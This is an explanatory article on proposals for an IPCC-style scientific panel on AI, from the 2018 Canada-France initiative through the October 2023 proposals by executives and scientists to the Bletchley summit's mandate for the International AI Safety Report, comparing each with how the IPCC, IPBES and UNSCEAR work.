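# Calls for an IPCC-style panel on AI and the making of the International AI Safety Report

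## What the IPCC does and what copying it would mean

The International AI Safety Report reviews research for governments on what the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do, what harm they might cause and how developers might limit it. The British government commissioned it at a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. Editions came out in May 2024, January 2025 and February 2026. The Report partly met a demand that scientists, technology executives and policy researchers have made since 2018 for an "IPCC for AI". This would be a standing international panel that assesses the evidence on AI as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UN set up in 1988, assesses the evidence on climate. The phrase could describe quite different panels, because the IPCC combines several arrangements and a new panel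 could copy some without the others.

### What a scientific assessment is

IPCC authors review published research, judge its quality, and tell governments what scientists know, what they dispute and what nobody knows yet. This is called a scientific assessment, and the authors run no experiments for it. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) distinguishes between producing evidence, synthesising it, and building scientific consensus on it. The paper credits the IPCC with both synthesis and consensus, but the International AI Safety Report with synthesis only. NeurIPS is a leading AI research conference.

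An assessor also makes no rules. The UN's radiation committee evaluates how much radiation people receive and how it affects them, and the International Atomic Energy Agency draws on those findings when it develops safety standards. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025), a United Nations University brief, argues that separating the two jobs protects the experts from political pressure and makes their work more credible. That is plausible, but the three bodies it examines most closely all separate them, so they offer no comparison with a body that does both.

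An assessor also doesn't tell governments what to do, as a policy adviser would. An IPCC author can write how much warming would follow from a given path of emissions, but leaves the choice of path to governments. Under the principles that govern its work, which the IPCC approved in 1998 and has amended since, reports should be neutral on policy even when they deal with facts that bear on a particular policy (IPCC, 2013). The scholarly chapter *Policy relevance and neutrality* quotes the IPCC's own formula, "policy-relevant and yet policy-neutral, never policy-prescriptive".

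### How the IPCC makes a report

The IPCC has 195 member governments (IPCC, 2024), and any country in the UN or the World Meteorological Organization may join. Their delegates meet in plenary at least once a year and decide by consensus the budget, the work programme, and the scope and outline of each report. They also elect a chair and a Bureau, currently of 34 people, who guide the scientific work for one assessment cycle. The IPCC does not pay them, according to its website. A cycle takes five to seven years, and the panel is partway through its seventh.

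Before anyone writes, a scoping meeting drafts an outline, which the plenary uses to decide whether to produce the report and on what schedule and budget. Governments and accredited observer organisations then nominate authors. Under the IPCC's published procedures (IPCC, 2018), the Bureau of the relevant working group selects authors from the nominees and from other experts it knows through their publications. It must aim for a range of scientific views, a balance of men and women, a mix of new and experienced authors, and at least one author (normally two or more) from a developing country. Hundreds of volunteers serve in three working groups, which cover the physical science of climate, the impacts of climate change and adaptation to them, and mitigation (ways to limit the change).

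IPCC authors work mainly from peer-reviewed papers. They have to describe any minority view that has serious scientific support, along with its arguments. They also use fixed terms to state their confidence in their findings, based on how strong the evidence is and how far the literature agrees. Bommasani explains that some of these terms correspond to set scales of likelihood.

Drafts go out for comment twice. Outside experts normally get eight weeks to review the first draft, and then governments and experts get at least eight weeks to review the second. Each government submits a single combined set of comments. Each chapter has two to four Review Editors, who did not write or review it and who help to keep it balanced. Once the report is final, the IPCC posts the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies online, so anyone can check which changes a government requested in writing and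 whether the authors made them.

At the last stage, delegates "accept" the full report as a whole, which means that they find it comprehensive, objective and balanced. Its cover carries a notice that they have not approved it in detail. They "approve" the shorter Summary for Policymakers line by line, agreeing on each sentence and consulting the lead authors to keep the wording consistent with the chapters. The procedures set aside five to seven working days for delegates to go through the Synthesis Report, which draws a whole assessment cycle together and has a summary of five to ten pages and a longer text of thirty to fifty. If delegates cannot reach consensus on a report, those who disagree explain their views and can have them put on record.

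### Two lighter designs

The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), which governments founded in 2012, is organised much like the IPCC but is more flexible. According to *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), member states help to scope each assessment and approve its summary, though usually in less detail than IPCC delegates do. Working groups form and dissolve as the topics require. Authors may use government and non-profit reports and the knowledge of indigenous and local communities alongside journal articles. Pouget and colleagues judge that this flexibility made the platform somewhat less consistent and less relevant to policy, and they cite a 2019 review that called for it to do more to inform policy.

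Governments have even less control over the United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR), which the General Assembly created in 1955. Thirty-one member states nominate its experts. Governments supply data, commission reports and comment on drafts, but they do not approve the final reports. The committee reports directly to the General Assembly, which gives the reports political standing by acknowledging them in resolutions. Pouget and colleagues doubt that this model would work for AI. They think it works for radiation partly because the science is fairly settled, the membership is small, and the committee avoids both the economic benefits of nuclear technology and the setting of safety standards.

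### What approval by governments costs and what it buys

Critics of the IPCC say that government approval slows its work and can soften its findings. Velasco and colleagues warn that governments may influence what a summary stresses or plays down. Pouget and colleagues mention accusations that the IPCC has been too optimistic about climate impacts for the sake of compromise. They think the risk is greatest where the science is least certain, such as when report authors assign likelihoods to future scenarios. Neither group documents a sentence that delegates weakened, so their evidence shows that governments have the opportunity to soften findings, but not how often they do it.

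IPCC delegates have to keep the summary consistent with the chapters, and the full chapters stay public. But authors may also alter chapters after acceptance to match the summary, as long as they list the changes, so wording agreed among diplomats can change the scientists' text. The summary is also the part that people use. *Politics of approval* observes that its sentences and figures end up in ministers' speeches, press coverage and UN reports. The same chapter finds that governments try to shape the text much earlier, when they elect the Bureau, settle the outline, nominate authors and comment on drafts. A panel that copied everything except the line-by-line approval session would still give governments several ways to influence the text.

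The IPCC's slowness has become a crisis since 2024. Governments have to agree on when the seventh assessment will appear, a decision that normally takes "a matter of minutes", Robert Vautard, a working-group co-chair, told Reuters. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) recounts that they had failed six times in a row by the October 2026 meeting in Addis Ababa, where the chair, Jim Skea, suspended the session without a timeline or a budget. Many European and small-island states want all three working-group reports published before governments take stock of the Paris climate agreement in late 2028, while India, Kenya, Saudi Arabia, Russia and China want more time.

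Both sides say they are defending the science. The Reuters report *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026) quotes Kenya's representative, the climate scientist Joyce Kimutai, who said that a very quick process "wouldn't be inclusive", because researchers in poorer countries struggle to publish in time and to take leave for unpaid work. Russia's economy ministry argued that tying the reports to UN negotiations would compromise the panel's independence. Lisa Schipper, an IPCC editor, said that some countries were using the debate as a "stalling tactic". The inclusion argument has some merit whatever the motives behind it, so the dispute is hard to settle by exposing those motives.

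In early December, governments agreed a 2027 budget at a resumed online session and put off a decision on the AR7 timeline until a meeting in Singapore in March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Vautard called the official account of that outcome "misleading", because the work would go on "under very difficult conditions". The dispute so far is about the schedule rather than any finding, which shows that a body that runs on consensus can stall long before its delegates start negotiating a summary.

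Defenders of approval reply that it binds governments to the findings. According to the IPCC, governments that endorse a report acknowledge the authority of its scientific content. The German news agency dpa, in Rhein-Zeitung's *Klimawandel* (2026), reports that delegates argue at length over particular phrases, but that every government then recognises the findings as a factual basis. A minister will find it hard to dispute a sentence at the next negotiation if their own delegation agreed to it. The record gives this argument some support, since IPCC assessments have informed every major UN climate agreement for three decades and contributed to the Paris goal of trying to hold warming to 1.5°C.

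Expertise alone does not guarantee that governments will accept an assessment. Velasco and colleagues cite an international assessment of agricultural science that ran from 2005 to 2008 and involved more than 400 experts. The assessment favoured agroecology over industrial farming, and countries including the United States, Canada and Australia rejected it.

"Binds" is still a strong word for what approval does. Governments that approve a summary accept its description of the world but promise nothing about what they will do. They can also leave the IPCC, as the United States, its largest funder, did in January 2026. The reply seems to me right that approval commits governments to the facts, but weak on how it affects their conduct. Agreement on the facts may be as much as an assessment can achieve.

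### Five questions for any proposal

A call for an "IPCC for AI" can therefore refer to several kinds of body. The IPCC, IPBES and UNSCEAR differ on five points, and anyone designing an AI panel has to decide each of them.

1. Who commissions it? Member governments in plenary order the IPCC's reports, while UNSCEAR owes its existence to a General Assembly resolution. Velasco and colleagues think that such a resolution brings wide recognition, at the price of a process that can take years to respond to a new issue.
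2. What does it cover? UNSCEAR keeps to the sources, levels and effects of radiation; the IPCC goes on to impacts and remedies. A wide remit draws in more governments and gives them more to disagree about.
3. Who writes it, and from what sources? Nominated volunteers working from journals make a different report from a small committee, or from a team that can use unpublished company data.
4. Who has the last word on the text? In the IPCC it lies with government delegates, at least for the summary. UNSCEAR's scientists can publish without their approval.
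5. How often does it report, and from what home? The home decides the money. The UN's regular budget keeps UNSCEAR stable and small. The IPCC relies on UN agencies and voluntary contributions, which allow it to be bigger and leave it exposed when a donor walks out, and IPBES has to keep raising money for a trust fund.

Much of the argument over these choices took place around two series of meetings. The AI summits bring together political leaders, company executives and researchers. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in 2023, and Seoul, Paris and Delhi followed in 2024, 2025 and 2026. Chinese and Western scientists have written joint statements at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, held in Ditchley, Beijing, Venice and Shanghai.

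## Calls for a scientific panel on AI, 2018 to October 2023

### The French and Canadian panel

In June 2018, just before a G7 summit, Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, announced a joint statement on AI. They called for an international study group of experts from government, industry and civil society that would become the global reference on the subject, according to *Signing of the Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from Mila, the Quebec research institute that Yoshua Bengio founded. That December the two governments announced a mandate for the group, now called the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. Simonite (2020) reported in *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI* that they meant to model it on the IPCC.

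The panel resembled the IPCC only loosely. Under its mandate, which the office of the Prime Minister of Canada published, it would write "reports and assessments, at the request of its members", much as IPCC governments commission theirs. But its mission was to "support and guide the responsible adoption of AI", which is closer to a policy adviser's job than an assessor's. It would also convene international projects and spread good practice. The mandate set no schedule for the reports and no procedure for choosing authors or reviewing drafts. Its eight sample themes ranged from data privacy to the future of work, and none mentioned the safety of AI systems.

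Members would also have had to endorse the ten values listed in the Government of Canada's draft *Declaration of the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (May 2019). One covers democratic institutions, the free market and freedom of the press. The IPCC does not require its members to endorse such values. China's government seems unlikely to have signed the draft.

By January 2020 the planned panel had become the Global Partnership on AI, and Simonite reported that every G7 country except the United States had agreed to join. The Trump administration thought the project "overly focused on regulation", according to Fox News' *US technology chief warns China twisting AI to target critics*. The administration changed its position that spring. On 27 May Michael Kratsios, the US chief technology officer, attacked the Chinese Communist Party's reported use of AI to punish its critics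 in an opinion piece, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence Can Serve Democracy* (2020). He wrote that G7 ministers would agree the next day to launch the partnership with other democracies.

Kratsios said that the United States had joined after a year of negotiations and changes to the group's scope. He had worked to make clear that it would "not be a standard-setting or policy-making body", according to LatestLY's *US Joins G7 Artificial Intelligence Group to Counter China*. (In February 2026 he went further and told the Delhi summit that his country "totally" rejected global governance of AI, as AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported.)

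An IPCC-style body could have met his condition in 2020, because assessors don't set standards or make policy, so American dislike of regulation can't be the whole reason the partnership turned into something else. Assessment had been only one of several jobs in the mandate, and by the launch it had become a lower priority. The fifteen founding members, who included India and the European Union but not China, wanted to "bridge the gap between theory and practice on AI policy", according to *Global artificial intelligence research council launches*, from the news service Science Business. FedScoop reported that in the first months of the pandemic they planned to share advice on broadband for telework, telemedicine and distance learning.

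The purpose Kratsios gave the partnership made it even less like the IPCC, because countries that join forces partly to counter China are badly placed to produce an account of the evidence that Chinese officials would accept. The French side did not acknowledge any change of plan. FCC Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members* presents the launch as the fulfilment of the 2018 statement. The partnership did keep some assessment work, in a working group on responsible AI that Bengio co-chaired and that issued expert reports.

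### The Commission on Frontier AI

Interest in new international bodies revived in 2023, after ChatGPT made large language models famous. Some of the first proposals were for a regulator. That spring three of OpenAI's co-founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, suggested that "superintelligence" (AI far more capable than people) would need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, soon backed the idea (Carnegie Endowment 2024).

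In July eleven researchers set out the choices more carefully. Three of them worked at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI; most of the others, Bengio among them, held university posts. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, listed eight things that an international body might do about AI and grouped them into four model institutions. They proposed:

- a Commission on Frontier AI, to build expert agreement on the opportunities and risks of the most advanced systems;
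- an Advanced AI Governance Organization, to set standards, help governments apply them and perhaps check that they comply;
- a Frontier AI Collaborative, to give poorer countries access to the technology;
- an AI Safety Project, to bring leading researchers together for technical work on safety.

Of the four proposed bodies, the Commission is the one that would carry out assessments. Ho and colleagues suggested three possible models for it: the IPCC, its biodiversity counterpart IPBES, and the scientific panel that studies ozone depletion under the Montreal Protocol. The Commission would have covered more than safety. It might have assessed how AI could help poor countries develop, how regulation affects innovation, who gets the benefits, and which capabilities could be used for both peaceful and harmful purposes.

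Ho and colleagues argued for a panel mainly on the grounds of timing. Governments might need to act together before some risks materialised, but there was no widely accepted account of where the technology was heading. Experts disagreed even about whether advanced AI could cause human extinction, and Ho and colleagues thought such disagreement might worsen as the effects of AI grew. If a representative group of experts could agree on an account, governments would have a common basis for preparing.

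Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this might fail, because future capabilities are hard to predict and researchers had published little on the risks of advanced AI. A recent IPCC assessment was written by 234 scientists from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers. An AI commission would have far less to assess. It might therefore have to be more active than the IPCC and stimulate research itself, by holding conferences, publishing research agendas and writing a "conceptual framework", as IPBES did, to give scattered work a common vocabulary.

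Ho and colleagues also recommend including experts who work at the cutting edge, because the field changes so quickly. In 2023 many of those experts worked for the companies whose systems the Commission would assess. They don't discuss this problem when they describe the Commission, and it came up again with the proposals of that autumn.

They worried about politics as much as the science. The Commission would need a buffer between the experts and officials who represent their countries' interests. If governments nominated the experts, as they do for the IPCC, the nominees would lack the protection from political pressure that a robust discipline like climate science provides. Broad membership would make the Commission more legitimate, but it might make agreement harder on a subject this uncertain and controversial. They thought the Commission could copy the IPCC's line-by-line approval where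 legitimacy mattered most.

The paper concludes that the Commission's aim is worthwhile "in most circumstances" but that the Commission may not be able to build consensus effectively, especially with broad political representation. It suggests that governments might do better with more agile advisory panels that have less political authority, because AI changes so fast. The paper's case for an IPCC-style body is therefore much weaker than its place at the head of the list suggests.

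### The executives' proposals of October 2023

In the two weeks before the British government's AI safety summit on 1 and 2 November, several people published proposals for a new body. On 19 October the Financial Times printed *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (2023) by Mustafa Suleyman and Eric Schmidt. Suleyman had co-founded DeepMind and then Inflection AI, which he was running. Schmidt had been Google's chief executive from 2001 to 2011.

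Suleyman and Schmidt argued that lawmakers did not yet understand what they were being urged to regulate. Before anyone charged "head first into over-regulating", they wanted an independent body of experts, the International Panel on AI Safety (IPAIS), to tell governments what AI systems could do and predict what was coming. They argued that its narrow scope would make it cheap to run.

Suleyman and Schmidt took from the IPCC the rule that the panel should do no primary research and make no policy proposals, which they thought would avoid conflicts of interest. It would gather the science and establish what the world does and doesn't know. They left out the governments. Computer scientists and researchers would staff and lead the panel "rather than political appointees or diplomats", and Suleyman and Schmidt mention no plenary and no approval of the text. Their claim that the panel would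 work in the same way as the IPCC is true only of the IPCC's authors. Without a part in the process, governments would have less reason to accept the findings.

The panel would also need a different kind of evidence. Suleyman and Schmidt wanted it to report which models exist, their technical specifications, who has deployed them and where they might be in three years. Companies hold much of this information, and most of it isn't published in journals. Suleyman and Schmidt hoped that companies would disclose more to a trusted body, even before any law required it. If a company refused, the panel would use public sources. They offered no evidence that trust would be enough in what they call "a tight commercial market", and a panel with no power to demand information would learn least about the systems that a company most wanted to protect.

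Five days later Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, compared the risks of AI with climate change in an interview with the Guardian. He said the world had taken too long to coordinate its response to climate change and added, "We can't afford the same delay with AI" (DailyAI, *DeepMind's CEO draws comparison between AI risks and the climate crisis*, 2023). He said oversight could start with a body similar to the IPCC (Milmo, *Treat risks of AI as seriously as climate crisis*, 2023). He also hoped for AI safety equivalents of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IBTimes UK, *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis*).

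The slow response to climate change that Hassabis regretted happened largely while the IPCC was at work, so the climate record isn't evidence that an assessment panel prevents delay. It better supports his wish to add other institutions afterwards.

On 27 October the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, published the fullest version of the IPAIS plan, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023). Suleyman and Schmidt wrote it with Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic, Carnegie's president Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the political scientist Ian Bremmer, Jason Matheny of the research organisation RAND, and the historian Philip Zelikow. The proposal set out seven design principles for the panel.

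1. **Global engagement.** Experts from around the world take part, so that governments and companies everywhere trust the research.
2. **Science-led and expert-driven.** People from companies, universities, governments and civil society write analyses free of opinion and commercial bias.
3. **Focused.** The panel deals with safety and security and leaves other questions about AI to other bodies.
4. **Impartial.** It protects companies' intellectual property, so that all the major players feel able to share detailed information.
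5. **Minimal entanglement with politics.** It takes on no power to regulate or make policy, but earns enough trust to inform those who do.
6. **Internationally recognised benchmarks.** It improves the ways in which people gather information about AI and promotes new common measures of progress.
7. **Independent.** It has a stable source of money that leaves its analysis completely free.

In the fourth principle, "impartial" means mainly that companies can give the panel secrets without fear. Readers would expect it to mean that the panel treats everyone's evidence alike. Protecting secrets may be necessary to get the information at all, but it would make the panel less open than the IPCC. The panel would know things it couldn't publish, so outsiders would have to take some of its findings on trust.

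The sixth principle goes beyond what the IPCC does. Where no agreed measures existed, the panel would "help produce them". Producing a test of what AI systems can do is research, or close to it, and eight days earlier Suleyman and Schmidt had said the panel would do no research. The change is understandable, because a panel can't summarise measurements that nobody has made. Other organisations, including a network of safety institutes, would still do most of the direct research.

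Suleyman and colleagues describe the panel as purely fact-finding, at least "initially", but they also ask it to estimate when AI will reach particular milestones. Experts disagree widely on such forecasts.

Suleyman and colleagues leave the difficult parts of the design for further discussion: how to fund the panel over the long term, win broad international support, govern the panel, and keep it out of political controversy. The fifth and seventh principles call for distance from politics and complete independence, but both depend on who pays and who appoints the experts. The IPCC settles such questions through its plenary. Suleyman and colleagues wanted to avoid the delays and bargaining that come with a plenary, but had not yet found an alternative.

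Suleyman and Amodei ran companies the panel would assess. A critic could say that the panel suited them because it would depend on what companies chose to share, have no powers, and give lawmakers a reason to wait for its findings. The proposal promises freedom from commercial bias, but it contains no rule on authors' conflicts of interest and no limit on the role of company staff.

The suspicion explains less than it seems to, because OpenAI's founders and Hassabis had similar interests and still asked for a counterpart to the nuclear agency, which would have constrained them more. Suleyman and colleagues say openly that the panel could lead to further cooperation. Whatever their motives, outsiders would have no reason to believe such a panel until it had the missing rules.

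The proposal had supporters close to the summit. Soon after it, the Carnegie Endowment (2023) wrote that it had been a leading advocate of an expert panel and that its staff had worked with the British government behind the scenes.

### What the scientists asked for

Two groups of scientists also published demands that month. Neither document asks for an "IPCC for AI", though readers have often counted them among the calls for one.

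The first, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), came out on 24 October, the same day as reports of Hassabis's interview. It had 24 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. They wrote that companies were racing to build systems that match or exceed people at most cognitive work, and that nobody yet knew how to make advanced autonomous systems safe. They wanted large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

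Most of their other demands concerned regulation. They wanted governments to make developers register their models and report incidents, to protect whistleblowers, and to monitor the use of supercomputers. Regulators should be able to test advanced systems for dangerous capabilities before release, and should hold developers liable for harms they could reasonably have foreseen. Governments should also be ready to license or pause the development of exceptionally capable future models. Until such rules existed, companies should publish "if-then" commitments, stating which safety measures they would take if a model showed a particular dangerous ability.

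In a short passage on international policy, Bengio and colleagues call for international safety standards and for national institutions that can help bring about international agreements and partnerships. They cite Ho and colleagues there but don't single out the Commission on Frontier AI, and the paper mentions no panel that would review evidence for governments. They published a policy supplement separately. Like Hassabis, they draw a lesson from climate change, which "has taken decades to be acknowledged and confronted", and they conclude that decades could be too long for AI. Unlike him, they propose rules without first proposing an assessment body.

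The second document came from the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which Bengio, Yao, Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University convened in October at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. Its aims included informing intergovernmental processes, according to the organisers' own account, FAR.AI's *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). Nineteen people signed the statement, which appeared in English and Chinese on 31 October, the day before the British summit. The full text is in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023).

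The signatories state that AI may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades, and then ask for the following:

- an "international coordination process" for advanced AI;
- compulsory registration of models above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies, along with government monitoring of large data centres and AI incidents;
- independent audits of the developers of the most capable models, who should also share their risk assessments with the authorities;
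- "red lines" that, if a system crossed them, would require its immediate shutdown, with governments cooperating to keep that ability;
- at least a third of developers' AI research spending on safety, with public agencies funding academic and non-profit work in at least the same proportion;
- a global network of institutions for research on AI safety and governance.

Some press coverage reported that the scientists wanted an international regulatory body, but the English and Chinese versions of the text both describe a coordination process (过程 in the Chinese) and name no organisation to run it. In the English version, registration and audits come under "domestic regulation", so each country would impose its own. The Chinese phrase means "government regulation", which is less specific but also suggests governments rather than a new international agency.

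The closest thing to an assessor in the statement is the network of institutions, which would conduct research but not review the evidence for governments. In a sense, the scientists had already made a small assessment of their own at Ditchley by agreeing on what the risks were, but governments took no part in it and had no reason to feel bound by it.

### Who wanted an assessor and who wanted a regulator

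The table sorts the calls by what their authors wanted.

| Call | Who made it | Scientific assessor | Regulator or binding rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Panel on AI, 2018 | Governments of Canada and France | In part: reports at members' request, beside advice on adopting AI | No |
| OpenAI co-founders, spring 2023 | Company leaders | No | Yes, like the International Atomic Energy Agency |
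| Ho and colleagues, July 2023 | Academics and company researchers | Yes, with doubts | Yes, as a separate body |
| Suleyman and Schmidt, 19 October 2023 | One serving and one former technology chief executive | Yes | No |
| Hassabis, 24 October 2023 | Company leader | Yes, as a first step | Yes, later |
| Bengio and colleagues, 24 October 2023 | Mostly academics | No | Yes, mainly national, with international standards |
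| Suleyman and colleagues, 27 October 2023 | Company leaders and policy experts | Yes | No |
| Ditchley statement, 31 October 2023 | Chinese and Western scientists | No | Yes, by governments, with international coordination |

In October 2023 the people asking for a scientific panel were mostly executives and policy experts, while the scientists who might have written its reports were asking for regulation. But the two groups were not opposed. Bengio and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield had co-written the July paper, which describes both an assessor and a regulator, and both signed the Ditchley statement. A scientist could want a panel and still think regulation was the more urgent message for a summit.

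The October documents differed on whether governments knew enough to act. Suleyman and Schmidt thought that politicians needed to understand the technology before they could manage it. Bengio and colleagues thought that governments already had reason to act, and that registration and testing would give regulators much of the information they lacked. On the second view, an assessment panel is useful but shouldn't delay action. A panel can do its work without governments having to wait for it, but the article by Suleyman and Schmidt puts the panel first, and a minister who wanted to postpone legislation could have cited it.

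A regulator can compel companies to report information that an assessor can only request. If Suleyman and Schmidt were right that much of the most advanced work happens inside companies, their panel would have worked better with the rules that Bengio and colleagues wanted.

### Whether the science was ready

The main scientific objection to an IPCC-style body was that AI research had no settled body of knowledge to assess. Ho and colleagues had made most of this case, arguing that the literature was thin, the field was changing rapidly, and it had no established discipline that could withstand pressure from politicians. Bengio and colleagues later conceded part of it. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, the revised version of their paper that *Science* published in May 2024, acknowledges "a lack of consensus" about how extreme risks arise and how to manage them, and estimates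 that 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications deal with safety.

Testing was also weak. Bengio and colleagues explain in the revised paper that evaluations of dangerous capabilities were then limited to spot checks and attempted demonstrations in particular settings. A test could sometimes prove that a model had a dangerous ability but couldn't reliably prove that it lacked one, because the ability might appear under slightly different conditions or after further training. Clean test results were therefore not enough for an assessor to report that a model was safe.

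The simplest reply, made in Suleyman and Schmidt's article, is that an assessment also records what people don't know. IPCC authors already do this. A report explaining where experts disagreed and why would have been useful to ministers in 2023, when many were hearing confident claims from both sides.

This answers the objection if the goal is to synthesize the evidence, but not if the goal is consensus. Bommasani drew this distinction in the paper on NeurIPS, but most of the calls did not make it. Suleyman and colleagues wanted an "actionable scientific consensus", and building consensus was the whole purpose of the Commission that Ho and colleagues described. A panel could have published a fair survey of the disagreements quite soon, though it is much more doubtful that it could have resolved any of them.

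One reply is that climate science was once young too. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, a later post on the OECD's AI policy website, suggests possible AI equivalents of Villach, the Austrian town where climate scientists met in 1985, three years before the IPCC began. They include the release of ChatGPT and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley. The parallel is partly fair, since the IPCC was founded before climate science was complete. But the scientists at Villach had nearly three decades of continuous carbon dioxide measurements and an accepted physical explanation of why the gas warms the planet. AI researchers in 2023 had no equivalent basis for predicting what the next generation of models could do.

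Supporters could also argue that a panel might help the science mature, through the research agendas and shared vocabulary that Ho and colleagues suggested or the common measures in the IPAIS plan. That is probably the strongest argument for starting early, but a panel founded for that reason would have little to report in its first years. Pouget and colleagues later tried to ease this problem by splitting the work between a slow, broad UN assessment and a narrow yearly report on advanced AI.

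In the revised paper, Bengio and colleagues proposed rules that would take effect automatically when AI systems reached set levels of capability and relax if progress slowed, so that people who disagreed about the pace of progress could still support the same law. Developers would have to make a safety case, an engineering term for a structured, evidence-based argument that a system's risks stay within acceptable limits. This would be easy for a weak system and much harder for a powerful one. Governments wouldn't need to agree beforehand on how dangerous AI would become, but they would need people who could judge whether a system had reached a threshold and whether a developer's safety case was sound.

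## What the Bletchley summit agreed and how it differed from the calls

### How the idea reached the summit

British officials were already planning an assessment when the executives published their proposals in October 2023. On 19 October, the day Suleyman and Schmidt's article appeared, Bloomberg published *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023). It described a draft of the summit's communiqué, dated 16 October, and accompanying documents that Britain had sent to people due to attend. In one of these, Britain proposed that academics from several countries should sit on a panel and write a yearly report on the "state of the science" in AI safety. They would summarise existing research and do none of their own, and each country at the summit would nominate its own experts. The article does not mention the IPCC, but governments also nominate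 experts to the IPCC, whose authors also do no new research.

The following week the Guardian reported that British officials supported an IPCC-style panel but apparently believed that the UN should oversee its creation. The newspaper named no official and gave no reason. If that was their view, they did not intend the plan in the Bloomberg papers to be the full panel. A summit host can commission a report from academics on its own authority, but a standing body of governments needs many countries to agree on its rules and budget.

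The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced the plan on 26 October at the Royal Society. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) said that governments should "take inspiration" from the IPCC, which he described as set up to reach an international scientific consensus. He said he would propose "a truly global expert panel", nominated by the countries and organisations at the summit, to publish a State of AI Science report. His description left out the role of governments in the IPCC, which Geden (2025) points out is an intergovernmental body and not a purely scientific one.

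It is hard to tell how far the published calls shaped this plan. Sunak credited the IPCC but none of the people who had asked for an AI panel. The most direct evidence of a link is the Carnegie Endowment's claim to have worked with British officials behind the scenes, and Carnegie is an interested party.

Britain's proposal was circulating by the day Suleyman and Schmidt's article came out, and the full IPAIS plan followed the day after Sunak's speech, so the timing doesn't fit a simple account in which the executives asked and Sunak complied. The executives may have put their case to officials privately beforehand. They may also have known what Britain intended and hoped to turn it into something larger, since they offered IPAIS, in the article on Mustafa Suleyman's website, as a way to "build towards a practical outcome" at the summit.

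Sunak's reasoning resembled that of Suleyman and Schmidt. A week after they argued that lawmakers needed to know what they were regulating, he asked how governments could write sensible laws for something they didn't yet fully understand. But he also called his reluctance to "rush to regulate" a point of principle, so he had his own reasons to like the argument.

### What governments agreed

On 1 November the governments at Bletchley issued a declaration promising to work on "building a shared scientific and evidence-based understanding" of AI risks and to sustain it as the technology improved (UK government, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). The declaration does not mention a report or a panel. The governments also resolved to support an international research network on frontier AI safety, similar to the one the Ditchley scientists had requested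 the day before. They defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day, along with some narrower systems that could cause similar harm.

The Report itself comes from a separate statement that Britain issued on 2 November as chair of the summit, the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). The mandate had these main parts:

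- **Content.** The Report would summarise the best existing research on the risks and capabilities of frontier AI, and identify priorities for further research. It would contain no new material.
- **Policy.** It would inform national and international policy but make no policy or regulatory recommendations.
- **Timing.** It would come out before the next summit.
- **People.** Yoshua Bengio would chair it, with the support of a group of leading AI academics. An Expert Advisory Panel of representatives from the participating countries and other partners would advise.
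- **Staff.** Britain would set up the Secretariat.

Ministers said in the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that South Korea would co-host a small virtual summit within six months and that France would hold the next in-person one a year later. Bengio therefore had about six months for a job that takes the IPCC five to seven years.

The British plan changed in two ways between October and 2 November. The report was no longer to be annual, since the statement promises one report and says nothing definite about another. In the October papers and in Sunak's Royal Society speech, experts nominated by governments were to write the report, but in the statement they only advise, while the Chair's academics write it. Sunak did not draw attention to this. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) told reporters and delegates on 2 November that "the whole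 international community" had agreed to his expert panel and that every country had committed to nominate experts.

If government nominees had written the text, the panel would have resembled an IPCC author team. Bengio instead had his own writers, a quiet change that gave governments less control over the text and less of a stake in it.

The word "agreed" also covers a range of commitments. In the Chair's statement, governments agreed to "support the development" of the Report. In the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), they "welcomed the UK's initiative", and digital ministers committed to working together on it. Neither text binds a government to pay for the Report, accept its findings or repeat it. Bengio later recalled, in his talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, that thirty countries had decided to create a panel inspired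 by the IPCC. His account gives the other governments a larger role than the British summary does, which describes them as welcoming a UK initiative.

### How the mandate compared with the calls

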